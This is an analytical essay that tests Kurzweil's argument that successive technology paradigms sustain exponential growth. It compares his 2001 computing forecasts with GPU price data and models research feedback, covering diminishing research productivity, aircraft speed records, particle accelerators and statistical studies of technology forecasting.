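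| Measure | Earlier growth | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | Doubled every 2.5 years up to 2006 | Less than one doubling, 2004–2024 |
| Speed of a single program | Doubled every 1.7 years, 1986–2003 | 3.5% a year after 2015, then somewhat faster |
| Transistor density | Doubled every 3 years | About 50% in total, 2020–2025 |
| Transistors in the largest processors | Doubled every 2 years, 1971–2000 | Doubled every 2 years, 2000–2024 |
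| 32-bit GPU operations per dollar | Doubled every 2.2 years, 2016–2022 | About 8% in total, 2022–2025 |

Even for a single type of chip, critics and defenders of the trend can each find a measure that supports them. According to the Bennett Institute for Public Policy (2023) at Cambridge, computing on ordinary processors became between 10 and 1,000 times cheaper over two decades, depending on how one measures performance. At the low end, the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled every six years, and at the high end every two. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), which also allows for new types of chip and for cloud computing, concludes that the cost of computation has kept falling rapidly, but that the decline has slowed since the mid-2010s. This is probably the fairest short description of the recent record, and it means that growth has slowed in the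 period when Kurzweil's formula has the doubling time falling below one year.

### Kurzweil's forecasts of 2001

Kurzweil's essay of 2001 made three predictions about computer hardware that people can now check.

He predicted that Moore's law would end no later than 2019, when the features of transistors would be "just a few atoms in width". The reason he gave was wrong, because in 2019 the narrowest parts of a leading transistor were about six nanometres wide, or a couple of dozen silicon atoms, and most features were much larger. Whether the law had ended by then depends on which version of it is meant. Transistor density was still rising, but more slowly than before, and the cost per transistor had largely stopped falling. In September 2022 the head of Nvidia declared Moore's law dead, and within days the head of Intel said it was alive and well.

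His second prediction was that three-dimensional circuits would be the sixth paradigm. By 2001, he wrote on Edge, dozens of projects were developing them and several had built small working systems. Manufacturers now stack more than 200 layers of cells in flash memory and place stacks of memory chips beside AI processors to supply them with data faster. But the circuits that do the calculating still mostly have a single layer of transistors. Heat is one of the main obstacles, since two layers of active logic give off twice as much heat through the same surface. The brain, which Kurzweil cited as a model for three-dimensional computing, avoids this problem because its connections run about ten million times more slowly than electronic circuits.

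Most of the gains since 2005 came from designs that do more calculations in parallel and leave out what a particular job doesn't need. Jurvetson's update of the chart, *122 years of Moore's Law* (2021), describes the lead in computing as passing from ordinary processors to GPUs and then to chips designed only for neural networks. He treats these shifts as like those from relays to tubes and from tubes to transistors. But all three kinds of chip are flat silicon integrated circuits, which Kurzweil counted as one paradigm and expected to run out. Counting each new chip design as a paradigm nearly guarantees that a successor will always arrive.

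The third prediction, the most precise, was that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in around 2023. Kurzweil's formula gives 1.1 × 10¹⁶ for 2023 and reaches his figure near the end of that year. Comparing the prediction with real hardware requires choosing a numerical precision. A calculation with 8-bit numbers costs much less than one with 32-bit numbers but is less exact, though often exact enough for neural networks. The table uses list prices, converted to year-2000 dollars because Kurzweil worked in constant dollars.

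| Hardware | Precision | Operations per second for $1,000 | Kurzweil's formula | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan X, 2016 | 32-bit | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 6.5 × 10¹³ | 5 times |
| RTX 4090, for 2023 | 32-bit | 9 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 120 times |
| RTX 4090, for 2023 | 8-bit | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 15 times |
| H100, for 2023 | 8-bit | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 95 times |
| RTX 5090, 2025 | 32-bit | 1 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 520 times |
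| RTX 5090, 2025 | 4-bit | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 32 times |

The price of the H100, an Nvidia chip for data centres, comes from a table in the online essay *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*. The essay uses Nvidia's operation count for the H100, which is doubled by a shortcut that only works when half the numbers are zero. The essay also labels the RTX 4090's 32-bit speed as 8-bit, which makes the card look eight times slower at 8-bit work than it is.

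A note on Jurvetson's page describes the Titan X as "perfectly on the line", although it was already at a fifth of the value given by Kurzweil's formula. The later version of the chart spans a 10¹⁹-fold improvement, and each mark on its scale is 100 times the one before. A fivefold shortfall takes up about a third of the space between two marks, so a reader could easily miss the start of a slowdown.

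*Halfway to the Singularity*, a critical essay, notes that by 2023 even Kurzweil's own data fell two orders of magnitude short of the formula. The Google computer in his data performs 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, about one-eightieth of the formula's value. For 2026 the formula gives 1.1 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000. An RTX 5090 would have to cost less than $30 to match that, even using 4-bit arithmetic.

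The forecast can be read more favourably, because Kurzweil said that his figures from 2000 onwards assumed neural-network calculations, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. Without that discount, his forecast for 2023 would be about 10¹⁴ conventional calculations per second, and the RTX 4090 comes within about 20% of this in 32-bit arithmetic. On this reading he was nearly right about conventional computing and too optimistic about the discount, since 8-bit arithmetic is only eight times faster than 32-bit on the same card and 4-bit is only 16 times faster on its successor. But his formula gives a plausible speed for an ordinary personal computer in 2000, with no sudden jump for the discount, so it's unclear how much of the discount the 2023 figure includes, though on either reading nobody could buy the speed he predicted for $1,000.

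Kurzweil wrote that even a very poor estimate of the brain's capacity would move his dates only slightly, because computing would improve by a factor of 100 in about six years, and faster later in the century. His argument holds only if the doubling time keeps getting shorter. At the rate GPUs improved between 2016 and 2022, a factor of 100 takes nearly 15 years, and at the rate since then it would take far longer.

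## What it takes for a chain of S-curves to stay exponential

Whether a chain of S-curves stays exponential depends on how often new paradigms arrive and how much higher each new ceiling is. Paradigms can replace one another for centuries without producing an exponential trend. In the invented example of the relay riders and the wire, the wire's ceiling was a hundred times higher, yet growth slowed from 24-fold in one decade to fourfold in the next.

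### The growth rate of a chain

Suppose that every paradigm follows an S-curve of the same shape, but that each one starts T years after the last and has a ceiling m times as high. At any date, each curve then stands at m times the level that its predecessor had reached T years earlier. The same holds for the envelope E, which follows whichever curve is highest:

E(t + T) = m·E(t)

A quantity that grows m-fold every T years has an average growth rate of ln(m)/T. If ceilings rise tenfold every ten years, the rate is ln(10)/10, or 0.23 per year, and the doubling time is ln 2/0.23, or about three years.

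The shape of the S-curves doesn't change this average, but each method must start out growing faster than the average to make up for its slow years near the ceiling. Suppose the curves are logistic and start out doubling every year and a half. At each handover, the old paradigm is at 91% of its ceiling and growing at 4% a year, while the new one is growing at 42%. Yet the envelope stays within about a third of a straight line on a logarithmic scale. On a chart covering many powers of ten, a reader would hardly notice that growth runs at less than half its average rate for two or three years in every ten.

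### Late successors and low ceilings

The table starts with one paradigm at its ceiling, then lists three successors. Each gap runs from one ceiling to the next, and the last column shows the growth the original trend would have produced by the same date.

| Case | Gaps (years) | Rise in ceiling | Doubling times (years) | Total growth | On trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On schedule | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 1,000-fold in 30 years | 1,000-fold |
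| Longer and longer gaps | 10, 15, 22.5 | 10, 10, 10 | 3.0, 4.5, 6.8 | 1,000-fold in 47.5 years | 56,000-fold |
| Smaller and smaller rises | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 5, 2.5 | 3.0, 4.3, 7.6 | 125-fold in 30 years | 1,000-fold |
| One successor 20 years late | 10, 30, 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 3.0, 9.0, 3.0 | 1,000-fold in 50 years | 100,000-fold |

If each gap is 50% longer than the last, growth never stops, but it is no longer exponential. The level after t years is (1 + t/20)^5.7, which is a power law, so each doubling takes longer than the one before.

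If the factor by which each new method raises the ceiling keeps halving, growth eventually stops. After 2.5 comes 1.25, and then 0.625, which would lower the ceiling. People would keep the method they had, and growth would end at about 156 times the starting level.

The effect of one late successor depends on whether later paradigms need it. If they do, every later paradigm also arrives 20 years late, and the envelope stays permanently at a hundredth of the original trend, even though its growth rate recovers. If they don't, the next paradigm can arrive on time and restore the trend. Kurzweil holds that people use each stage of technology to create the next, so by his account a delay would carry over to later paradigms.

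The argument from paradigm succession therefore works only if successors arrive at regular intervals T and raise the ceiling by the same factor m each time. (A bigger rise can make up for a longer gap, since the long-run growth rate is ln(m)/T.) But a ceiling that rises this way is already an exponential trend, observed once per paradigm. Assuming both conditions comes close to assuming the conclusion, unless there is an independent reason to expect them.

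In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the time between paradigm shifts was halving every decade, which would make growth faster than exponential if each paradigm still raised the ceiling by the same factor. The computing record doesn't fit this pattern. The gaps between the first machines of successive paradigms in Nordhaus's data are 37, 3, 14 and 15 years, and no sixth paradigm has taken over in the 55 years since the first microprocessor.

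### A few large steps or many small ones

If the gaps between successors vary at random around a stable average, the growth rate still settles down in the very long run, but that may take many paradigms. Suppose a successor is equally likely to arrive at any moment, with one every ten years on average, and each raises the ceiling tenfold. Over 50 years, the expected number of successors is five, but there is about a one-in-four chance of fewer than three or more than seven. Three successors would raise the ceiling 1,000-fold, and seven would raise it ten-million-fold. About one gap in 20 would last 30 years or more.

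Small steps average out much better than large ones. The same trend could come from 10% improvements that arrive at random times, on average about every five months. After 50 years, the level would have about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of three of the trend.

A steady stream of small improvements probably explains more of computing's regularity than paradigm succession does. By Nordhaus's figures, computing per dollar improved by a factor of a few million between the 1970s and the early 2000s, nearly all of it through improvements to integrated circuits. A forecaster can reasonably expect small improvements to the present paradigm to continue for a while, but that doesn't help predict when the next paradigm will arrive.

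### Kurzweil's feedback from computers to knowledge

Kurzweil does offer an independent reason for steady growth, which is that better computers help people to design better computers. With constant spending, his model of this feedback is dW/dt = cW, where W is knowledge and computing power is proportional to it. A more general version is

dW/dt = c·W^φ

where φ (the Greek letter phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the growth of knowledge. When φ isn't 1, the solution is

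W^(1−φ) = W₀^(1−φ) + (1 − φ)ct

With φ = 0.5 this becomes W = (√W₀ + ct/2)², which is only quadratic growth. The table shows how a quantity grows if it starts at 1 with an initial doubling time of two years.

| φ | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 63 |
| 0.9 | 194 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| 1.1 | 135,000 | infinite by year 29 |

The model gives an exponential only if φ is exactly 1. If φ is slightly lower, the growth rate keeps falling, and if it is slightly higher, the formula reaches infinity in a finite time. The economist Charles Jones made the same criticism of models of economic growth in 1995, and pointed out that nothing in the theory requires φ to be 1.

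Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative because, he argues, independent innovations multiply one another's effects. For example, better transistors, wiring and processor design can each make a computer several times as fast. But if every innovation multiplied computing power by a fixed factor, and faster computers produced innovations in proportion to their speed, the growth rate would double every time computing power doubled. Since the 1940s, computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of billions, while its growth rate has changed by less than a factor of three. Later innovations must therefore have been much harder to find or have had smaller effects. Kurzweil gives no reason why this should exactly offset the advantage of better tools and leave φ at 1.

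Computing power does feed back into chip design. The Shape of Code's *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* (2022) recounts that a chip with twice as many transistors used to need twice as many engineers to design it. From the 1980s, design software took over more of the detailed work, and engineers could concentrate on the higher levels. The blog estimates that without this software, chips would have stopped at around 150,000 transistors. That figure is a guess, but nobody could lay out billions of transistors by hand. Still, the software mostly kept design work from growing out of control, which is a much weaker effect than speeding up progress in proportion to computing power.

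### The roadmap as a self-fulfilling forecast

Companies can also make progress regular by planning for it. Moore's law began as an observation, but Moore later said it became something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry" (Bits&Chips, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

Eli Noam's *Moore's Law at risk from industry of delay* (2006) explains how the forecast could correct the industry's pace in both directions. A company that fell behind the expected rate knew it had to add engineers, money or partners, while one that got too far ahead risked designing products nobody was ready to buy.

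Intel relied on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment, so it had a particular interest in keeping everyone on the same timetable. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore and his associates promoted Moore's law throughout the industry for this reason, and then helped set up official roadmaps that fixed the direction and pace of innovation.

In *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, Flamm (2004) describes Moore's law up to the 1980s as a "self-reinforcing expectations mechanism". Companies kept to its schedule because they expected their competitors to, even if a slower pace would have been more profitable for all of them. In 1992 the American industry published its first national roadmap. Chip makers and their suppliers worked out which technologies the next generations would need, agreed on when each had to be ready, and directed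 extra research at problems that might hold up the rest.

The industry then sped up. For decades it had introduced a new generation of manufacturing technology about every three years, and the 1994 roadmap was still based on that interval. The next generation arrived a year early, and the 1997 roadmap used a two-year interval. The 1999 edition returned to a slower cycle, but manufacturers ignored it and again introduced the next generation after two years.

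Flamm's figures show how much the interval between generations matters. Each generation halved the area of a component, and cleverer design of memory chips cut the remaining area by another 30%. If the cost per area of silicon stayed constant, a component therefore cost 35% as much as in the previous generation, so m is 1/0.35, or about 2.9. The number of components per dollar then doubles every 2.0 years with three years per generation, and every 1.3 years with two.

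Flamm thinks it may be impossible to tell how much of the acceleration came from coordination. Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers were becoming serious competitors at the same time, which gave American companies a reason to hurry anyway. He also says there was "nothing inevitable about Moore's Law", which counts against treating it as one instance of a general law of technology.

A roadmap can shorten the gap between generations, but it can't raise a physical ceiling or stop costs from rising. In *Future Prospects for Moore's Law*, Texas Instruments engineer Doering describes the 2003 roadmap as a rolling 15-year extrapolation of recent trends. About 1,000 people updated it and marked each target with the estimated risk of missing it. Even with this planning, the time memory chips took to quadruple in capacity had slipped from three years to four, because manufacturers had stopped making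 the chips larger. Doering expected rising costs, rather than a sharp technical limit, to end progress.

The roadmaps also coordinated improvements within one paradigm, where the industry broadly knew what it needed to build next. They did much less to help the industry move to a new paradigm. In 2004, Doering wrote, there was considerable debate over what, if anything, would replace the standard type of silicon transistor, and the roadmaps could only call for more research. The international roadmap ended in 2016, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, and the industry still had no replacement for that transistor.

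### More researchers for each doubling

Another way to keep a trend going is to put more researchers on it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, calculated that keeping chip density doubling every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. The growth rate stayed fairly steady, but each researcher contributed only about an eighteenth as much to it, so research productivity halved roughly every ten years.

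These numbers give a rough estimate of φ. If N is the number of researchers, the equation becomes

dW/dt = c·N·W^φ

W then grows at a constant rate g only if N grows at a rate of (1 − φ)g. Chip density grew at about 35% a year, while research grew 18-fold over 43 years, or 6.7% a year. So 1 − φ is 6.7/35, or about 0.19, and φ is about 0.8. Knowledge made further progress easier, but by less than Kurzweil's model requires, and growth in research made up the difference.

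The measure has several weaknesses. Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of "researchers" by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. This isn't a headcount, as the OECD points out, because research budgets also pay for equipment and materials. Companies also spent part of the money on making chips faster or reducing their power use, which density doesn't measure. The result is also sensitive to the data. An earlier draft, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), put the increase at 75 times instead of 18, which would lower φ to about 0.7. The revision therefore changes the size of the effect but not its direction.

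The calculation also assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as much progress, an assumption that the blog Nintil questions. Researchers in large efforts often duplicate each other's work. If each doubling of the number of researchers raised output by only 70%, the 18-fold increase would mean that progress had become about nine times as hard, though the industry would still have needed 18 times as many researchers to keep up the pace.

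Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to measuring researchers' progress by percentage growth. Chips had become some 32 million times as dense, so the latest doubling added vastly more density than the first. *Must-Read* therefore finds it hardly surprising that the latest doubling took 25 times as many researchers, the figure in the version it discusses. This is a fair criticism of the phrase "harder to find", because each researcher was adding far more density than before in absolute terms. But forecasting an exponential trend means assuming constant percentage growth, which did become harder. Kurzweil's model has the same problem if exponential growth is an odd thing to expect from a fixed number of researchers.

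Others accept the measurements but dispute the explanation. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* rejects the view that the decline comes from the nature of ideas. If people have instead become worse at organising research, better institutions could reverse some of the decline. But that explanation would have to account for a very large effect in semiconductors, where intense competition gave companies strong reasons to use their researchers well.

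### When the inputs stop growing

Research on chips could grow so fast because the industry was growing faster than the economy. By Flamm's figures, semiconductor manufacturing made up 0.09% of American output in 1965 and 0.77% in 1997. If that share had kept rising at the same pace, it would have reached 100% in about 2070. Long before then, growth in spending on chip research would have had to slow to the economy's growth rate or below it.

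With φ at 0.8, a slowdown in research means a slowdown in the trend. The calculations below start with density doubling every two years and then change only the number of researchers:

| Researchers | Growth after 10 years | Growth after 20 years | Doubling time after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep growing at 6.7% a year | 32-fold | 1,024-fold | 2 years |
| Stop growing | 14-fold | 81-fold | 4.7 years |

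If the number of researchers shrank by 2% a year, density could never rise more than about 2,000-fold, even if the laws of physics allowed much more, because the remaining researchers could make only a finite amount of progress in total. Such a decline in researchers is possible in countries with ageing populations.

An exponential trend can thus depend on exponential growth in the money and people behind it. This makes past data a poor guide to the future, even when they fit a straight line perfectly. A forecaster who sees steady doublings in chip density can't tell from those alone whether φ is 1 and research was constant, or φ is 0.8 and research was growing at 6.7% a year. The two explanations predict very different futures once research stops growing.

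### Thorstad on diminishing returns and machine researchers

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that research productivity normally falls. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

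Thorstad's main target is the claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they far surpass humans. The philosopher David Chalmers supported this claim with the principle that a designer's ability to design intelligent systems always increases in proportion to its intelligence, which is much like setting φ to at least 1. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person, helped create the computer, while an average person would have created nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it can't show that the same proportion will hold after many rounds of improvement.

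Kurzweil expects machines to take over research when humans can no longer keep up. Thorstad answers that this wouldn't remove diminishing returns, because the difficulty lies in the problems, whoever works on them. He is right about that, but machine researchers could still make up for it by becoming more numerous. If computers did all the research, N would rise in proportion to W, and with φ at 0.8 the equation would become

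dW/dt = c·W·W^0.8 = c·W^1.8

This is faster than exponential growth, even though ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues measured. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for an intelligence explosion already allow for diminishing research productivity.

His case is stronger where he doubts that N would rise in proportion to W. One reason is that greater computing power may not bring proportionally greater ability. He cites a survey of five fields, including chess, weather forecasting and protein folding, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The chess result is less clear than it looks, because each gain of 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds.

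Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. If machines could speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole process would become at most ten times as fast. Chip makers would still have to obtain materials, build factories and supply them with power, and Thorstad doubts that all of these steps could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. A tenfold speed-up would be enormous, but it could happen only once. Any further speed-up would have to come from the remaining tenth.

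## Trends in other technologies, with and without a successor

Kurzweil argues mainly from computing, where a new technology has succeeded an old one four times. Aircraft and particle accelerators also went through a series of methods, and each had a long exponential trend. Both trends slowed sharply even though engineers had ideas for going further.

### Aircraft speed

Alberto Santos-Dumont set the first official speed record for an aeroplane, 41 km/h, near Paris in 1906. The table lists some later records for aircraft that took off under their own power.

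| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Deperdussin racer | Piston and propeller | 204 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston and propeller | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Turbojet | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Turbojet | 1,822 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Turbojet, partly working as a ramjet | 3,332 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Turbojet, partly working as a ramjet | 3,530 |

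From 1913 to 1965 the record doubled about every 13 years, and the records in between are all within 15% of that trend.

The change from propellers to jets fits Kurzweil's account well. A propeller's tips move faster than the aircraft, and as they approach the speed of sound, shock waves waste more and more of the engine's power. The speed record for piston-engined aircraft rose by only 3% between 1939 and 1969. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, had patented a jet engine in 1930 because he expected propellers to fail at the speeds and heights he had in mind. He was therefore working on a successor before propeller aircraft approached their maximum speed, and jets were ready soon after they did.

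The SR-71's speed record has stood for 50 years. Astral Codex Ten describes the record's history as three or four generations of technology, the last of which was the ramjet, an engine that uses the aircraft's forward motion to compress incoming air. In that account, the ramjet reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and there was no economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. The account is right about the lack of will, but ramjets can go faster than that. An uncrewed American test vehicle with a ramjet flew at more than 4,500 km/h in the 1950s. In 2004 NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached about 11,000 km/h with a more advanced version of the engine, which ran for around ten seconds.

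The crewed, rocket-powered X-15 had also flown much faster than the SR-71 nine years earlier, reaching 7,274 km/h in 1967. A B-52 bomber had to carry it into the air, so it doesn't count for the official record. Whether and when the trend ended depends on which craft count. The last column below shows when the trend of 1913–1965 would have reached each speed.

| What counts | Top speed (km/h) | Year reached | Year on the old trend |
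|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft that take off under their own power | 3,530 | 1976 | 1966 |
| All crewed aircraft, including the X-15 | 7,274 | 1967 | 1980 |
| Crewed capsules returning from the Moon | about 40,000 | 1969 | 2011 |
| Uncrewed spacecraft | 692,000 | 2024 | 2064 |

If every vehicle is counted, speed is therefore still decades ahead of its trend. However, the spacecraft in the last row, the Parker Solar Probe, got most of its speed by falling towards the Sun, which isn't a useful way to travel. To match the old trend, the official record would have to be about 88,000 km/h today. Nothing that flies like an aircraft could reach that speed, since a craft at about 28,000 km/h is already fast enough to orbit the Earth.

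That ceiling was still eight times higher than the SR-71's record, so it doesn't explain why progress stopped in the 1970s. Heat was a more immediate problem. Air that an aircraft brings to a halt reaches a temperature of roughly

T = T₀(1 + 0.2M²)

where T₀ is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvin and M is the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At high altitude this gives about 420°C for the SR-71's record speed and about 1,850°C for twice that speed. The second figure is somewhat too high, because very hot air absorbs energy in ways that the formula ignores, but it is well above the melting point of titanium, the SR-71's main material. On the X-15's fastest flight, the heat damaged the aircraft so badly that it never flew again.

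Engineers might have solved this problem with enough money, but each doubling of speed was worth less to passengers than the one before. Doubling an airliner's speed from 450 to 900 km/h saves about six hours between London and New York. The next doubling saves three hours, and the one after that an hour and a half. The armed forces wanted fast aircraft to deliver bombs and take photographs, but by the 1960s they had missiles and satellites that could do these jobs without a pilot.

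Astral Codex Ten suggests that a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next paradigm, but the airlines did not predict it. By the late 1960s, 26 of them had reserved 122 of the supersonic airliners Boeing was planning. The US Congress stopped funding the project in 1971. Britain and France did build a supersonic airliner, Concorde, but only 14 entered airline service, and since 2003 passengers have again flown at about 900 km/h.

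### Particle accelerators

A particle accelerator gives protons or electrons a great deal of energy and makes them collide so physicists can study what comes out. In the 1950s M. Stanley Livingston, an American physicist who had helped build the first cyclotrons, plotted the energy of each type of accelerator against time. The energy of each type levelled off, but the highest energy reached by any type followed close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The Livingston plot, which other physicists have kept up to date, is probably the best example of paradigm succession outside computing.

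Each new design dealt with a specific problem in the one before:

- The earliest machines drove particles through a single high voltage, and sparks limited them to a few million volts.
- The cyclotron, from the early 1930s, applied a smaller voltage many times while a magnet bent the particles into a spiral. As particles approached the speed of light, they fell out of step with the voltage.
- The synchrocyclotron of 1946 kept them in step by changing the voltage's frequency. Its magnet had to cover the whole spiral and weighed thousands of tons.
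- The proton synchrotron of 1952 strengthened its magnetic field as the particles gained energy. This kept them on one circle, so it needed magnets only around a ring.
- Strong focusing, which Livingston helped to invent in 1952, squeezed the beam into a narrow pipe and made the magnets much smaller.
- Proton colliders, from 1971, sent two beams into each other instead of firing one at a fixed target.

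Colliders also changed what it made sense to measure. When a fast proton hits one at rest, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward, and the energy available to create new particles grows only as the square root of the beam's energy. In a head-on collision, all of it is available. To match two proton beams of energy E, a machine with a fixed target would need a beam of energy

2E² / mc²

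where mc² is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, 0.938 GeV. (A GeV is the energy that a proton gains from a billion volts.) Versions of the Livingston plot that include colliders usually show this equivalent energy.

The table shows how many years a tenfold increase in energy took between successive machines in a series of four leading ones: a cyclotron of 1932 (0.0012 GeV), Brookhaven's synchrotron of 1960 (33 GeV), Fermilab's Tevatron collider in 1987 (900 GeV per beam) and CERN's Large Hadron Collider in 2022 (6,800 GeV per beam).

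| Measure | 1932–1960 | 1960–1987 | 1987–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of one beam | 6 | 19 | 40 |
| Energy available to create new particles | 7 | 11 | 40 |
| Equivalent energy with a fixed target | 6 | 6 | 20 |

By the last measure, new designs sustained exponential growth for 55 years, and energy rose about a billionfold. By the other two, growth had already slowed after 1960. Growth slowed sharply after 1987 by all three measures.

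The reason is mostly the size of the ring. A proton's energy in GeV is about 0.3·B·R, where B is the strength of the magnetic field in tesla and R is the radius of the bend in metres. Superconducting magnets can produce fields about four times as strong as ordinary iron ones, which gave physicists a large one-time gain. With magnets of a given strength, a ring must be ten times as large to reach ten times the energy.

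The United States began to build such a ring in Texas. The Superconducting Super Collider was to be 87 kilometres around and to produce collisions of 40,000 GeV. If it had opened around 2000, it would have exceeded the roughly 27,000 GeV of available energy projected for that date by the 1960–1987 trend. Congress cancelled it in 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and the expected total cost had passed $10 billion.

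In 1979, Toshiki Tajima and John Dawson proposed a different method, which accelerates electrons on waves in a plasma (a gas of charged particles). In an experiment published in 2019, physicists at Berkeley used it to give electrons almost 8 GeV in 20 centimetres, which takes hundreds of metres in a conventional accelerator. But nobody has yet built a plasma accelerator that could replace a large collider. A promising substitute with a much higher limit has not been enough to keep this trend going.

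### Whether technologies improve smoothly

Anyone can choose cases that suit their side, so larger samples are better evidence. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, tested the usual curves on 25 technologies from six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each technology, they recorded the best product on sale each year by one technical measure, such as light per watt, which gave them 804 observations. They fitted nine models to all but the last five years of each series and checked how well each model predicted those five years.

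In their own model, performance stays flat for a while and then jumps. The table shows median errors on a logarithmic scale for five of the models. An error of 0.20 means a forecast was off by about 22%, and 0.45 by about 57%. The last column is for versions that also used information such as the number of competing technologies.

| Model | Past performance only | With other information |
|---|---|---|
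| Steps and waits | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No further improvement | 0.24 | – |
| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Gompertz S-curve (a less symmetrical kind) | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |

When the models used only past performance, assuming that a technology would stop improving gave better forecasts than an exponential or an S-curve. This assumption did well partly because the best product often stays the best for years. Incandescent lamps went almost 20 years on average between improvements, while magnetic storage went about 15 months. The test also covered only five years, and assuming no improvement would do much worse over 20. Still, the result counts against the first premise of Kurzweil's argument, that every paradigm follows an S-curve, since many of these technologies improved in irregular steps.

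Some handovers also reversed temporarily. Flat LCD screens first overtook cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, but the tubes regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001. Sood and colleagues also found that technologies with more competitors improved in smaller steps and after longer waits, possibly because rivals divide the available money and researchers. If so, the "at least twenty paradigms" that Kurzweil saw as candidates to replace the silicon chip may have slowed one another down.

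One of their findings, that newer technologies improved faster than older ones, supports Kurzweil. The difference may partly reflect the choice of markets. The oldest technologies in the sample are mostly batteries and lamps, while many of the newest store, print or transmit data.

Costs change more smoothly than the performance of the best product. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compares six formulas for forecasting costs, using 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. It tests each formula by making forecasts from various past dates, using only the data up to then, and comparing them with what happened. The formulas include a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative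 production doubles. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind.

Moore's law and Wright's law did about equally well because production usually grew exponentially too. If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g and cost is proportional to cumulative production to the power −w, then cost falls exponentially at rate w·g, as Moore's law predicts. If production growth slows, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall more slowly, even if the technology is nowhere near a physical limit, while Moore's law predicts that cost will keep falling at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues also tried a formula combining the two laws, which fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

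Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* reviews a decade of later research on such models. In one of the studies it covers, Lafond and two colleagues examined the Second World War, when demand for weapons depended on the war rather than on falling prices. They attributed about half of the fall in the cost of military products to experience in making them and half to the passage of time. On this evidence, a cost trend depends partly on how much people keep buying.

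### How forecast errors grow with time

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, provide a way to work out how far a trend forecast is likely to be wrong. They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, follows a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average change per year, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Suppose a technology's cost falls by 10% a year on average but rises by 5% in one bad year. An ordinary trend line predicts that the cost will return to the line the next year, whereas a random walk permanently shifts the expected path up, because later progress starts from the higher cost.

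A forecaster who estimates the drift from m years of data and looks τ years ahead faces an error with a variance of

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate year by year. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with every year of the forecast. The terms are equal when τ = m, which means forecasters are looking as far ahead as their data go back. At that point, half the variance comes from not knowing the true trend, and at longer horizons more than half does.

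Solar panels show how this works. In 2013 they cost 82 cents per watt. From 33 years of data, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and shocks of 0.15. The calculation for 2023 runs as follows:

1. Ten years of drift multiply the cost by e⁻¹, which gives a central forecast of 30 cents.
2. With τ = 10 and m = 33, the variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/33), or 0.29.
3. Good years tend to follow good years, and bad years bad ones. Farmer and Lafond's correction for this raises the variance by a factor of about 1.8, to 0.53, which makes the standard deviation 0.73.
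4. An interval of two standard deviations either side covers about 95% of outcomes. It runs from 4.3 times below the central forecast to 4.3 times above it, or from 7 cents to $1.29.

Panels actually sold for roughly 15 to 30 cents in 2023, before adjusting for inflation. The forecast was good, but its interval was so wide that the price was unlikely to fall outside it. For 2030 the interval is 2 cents to $1.18, with about a 5% chance that panels cost at least as much as in 2013.

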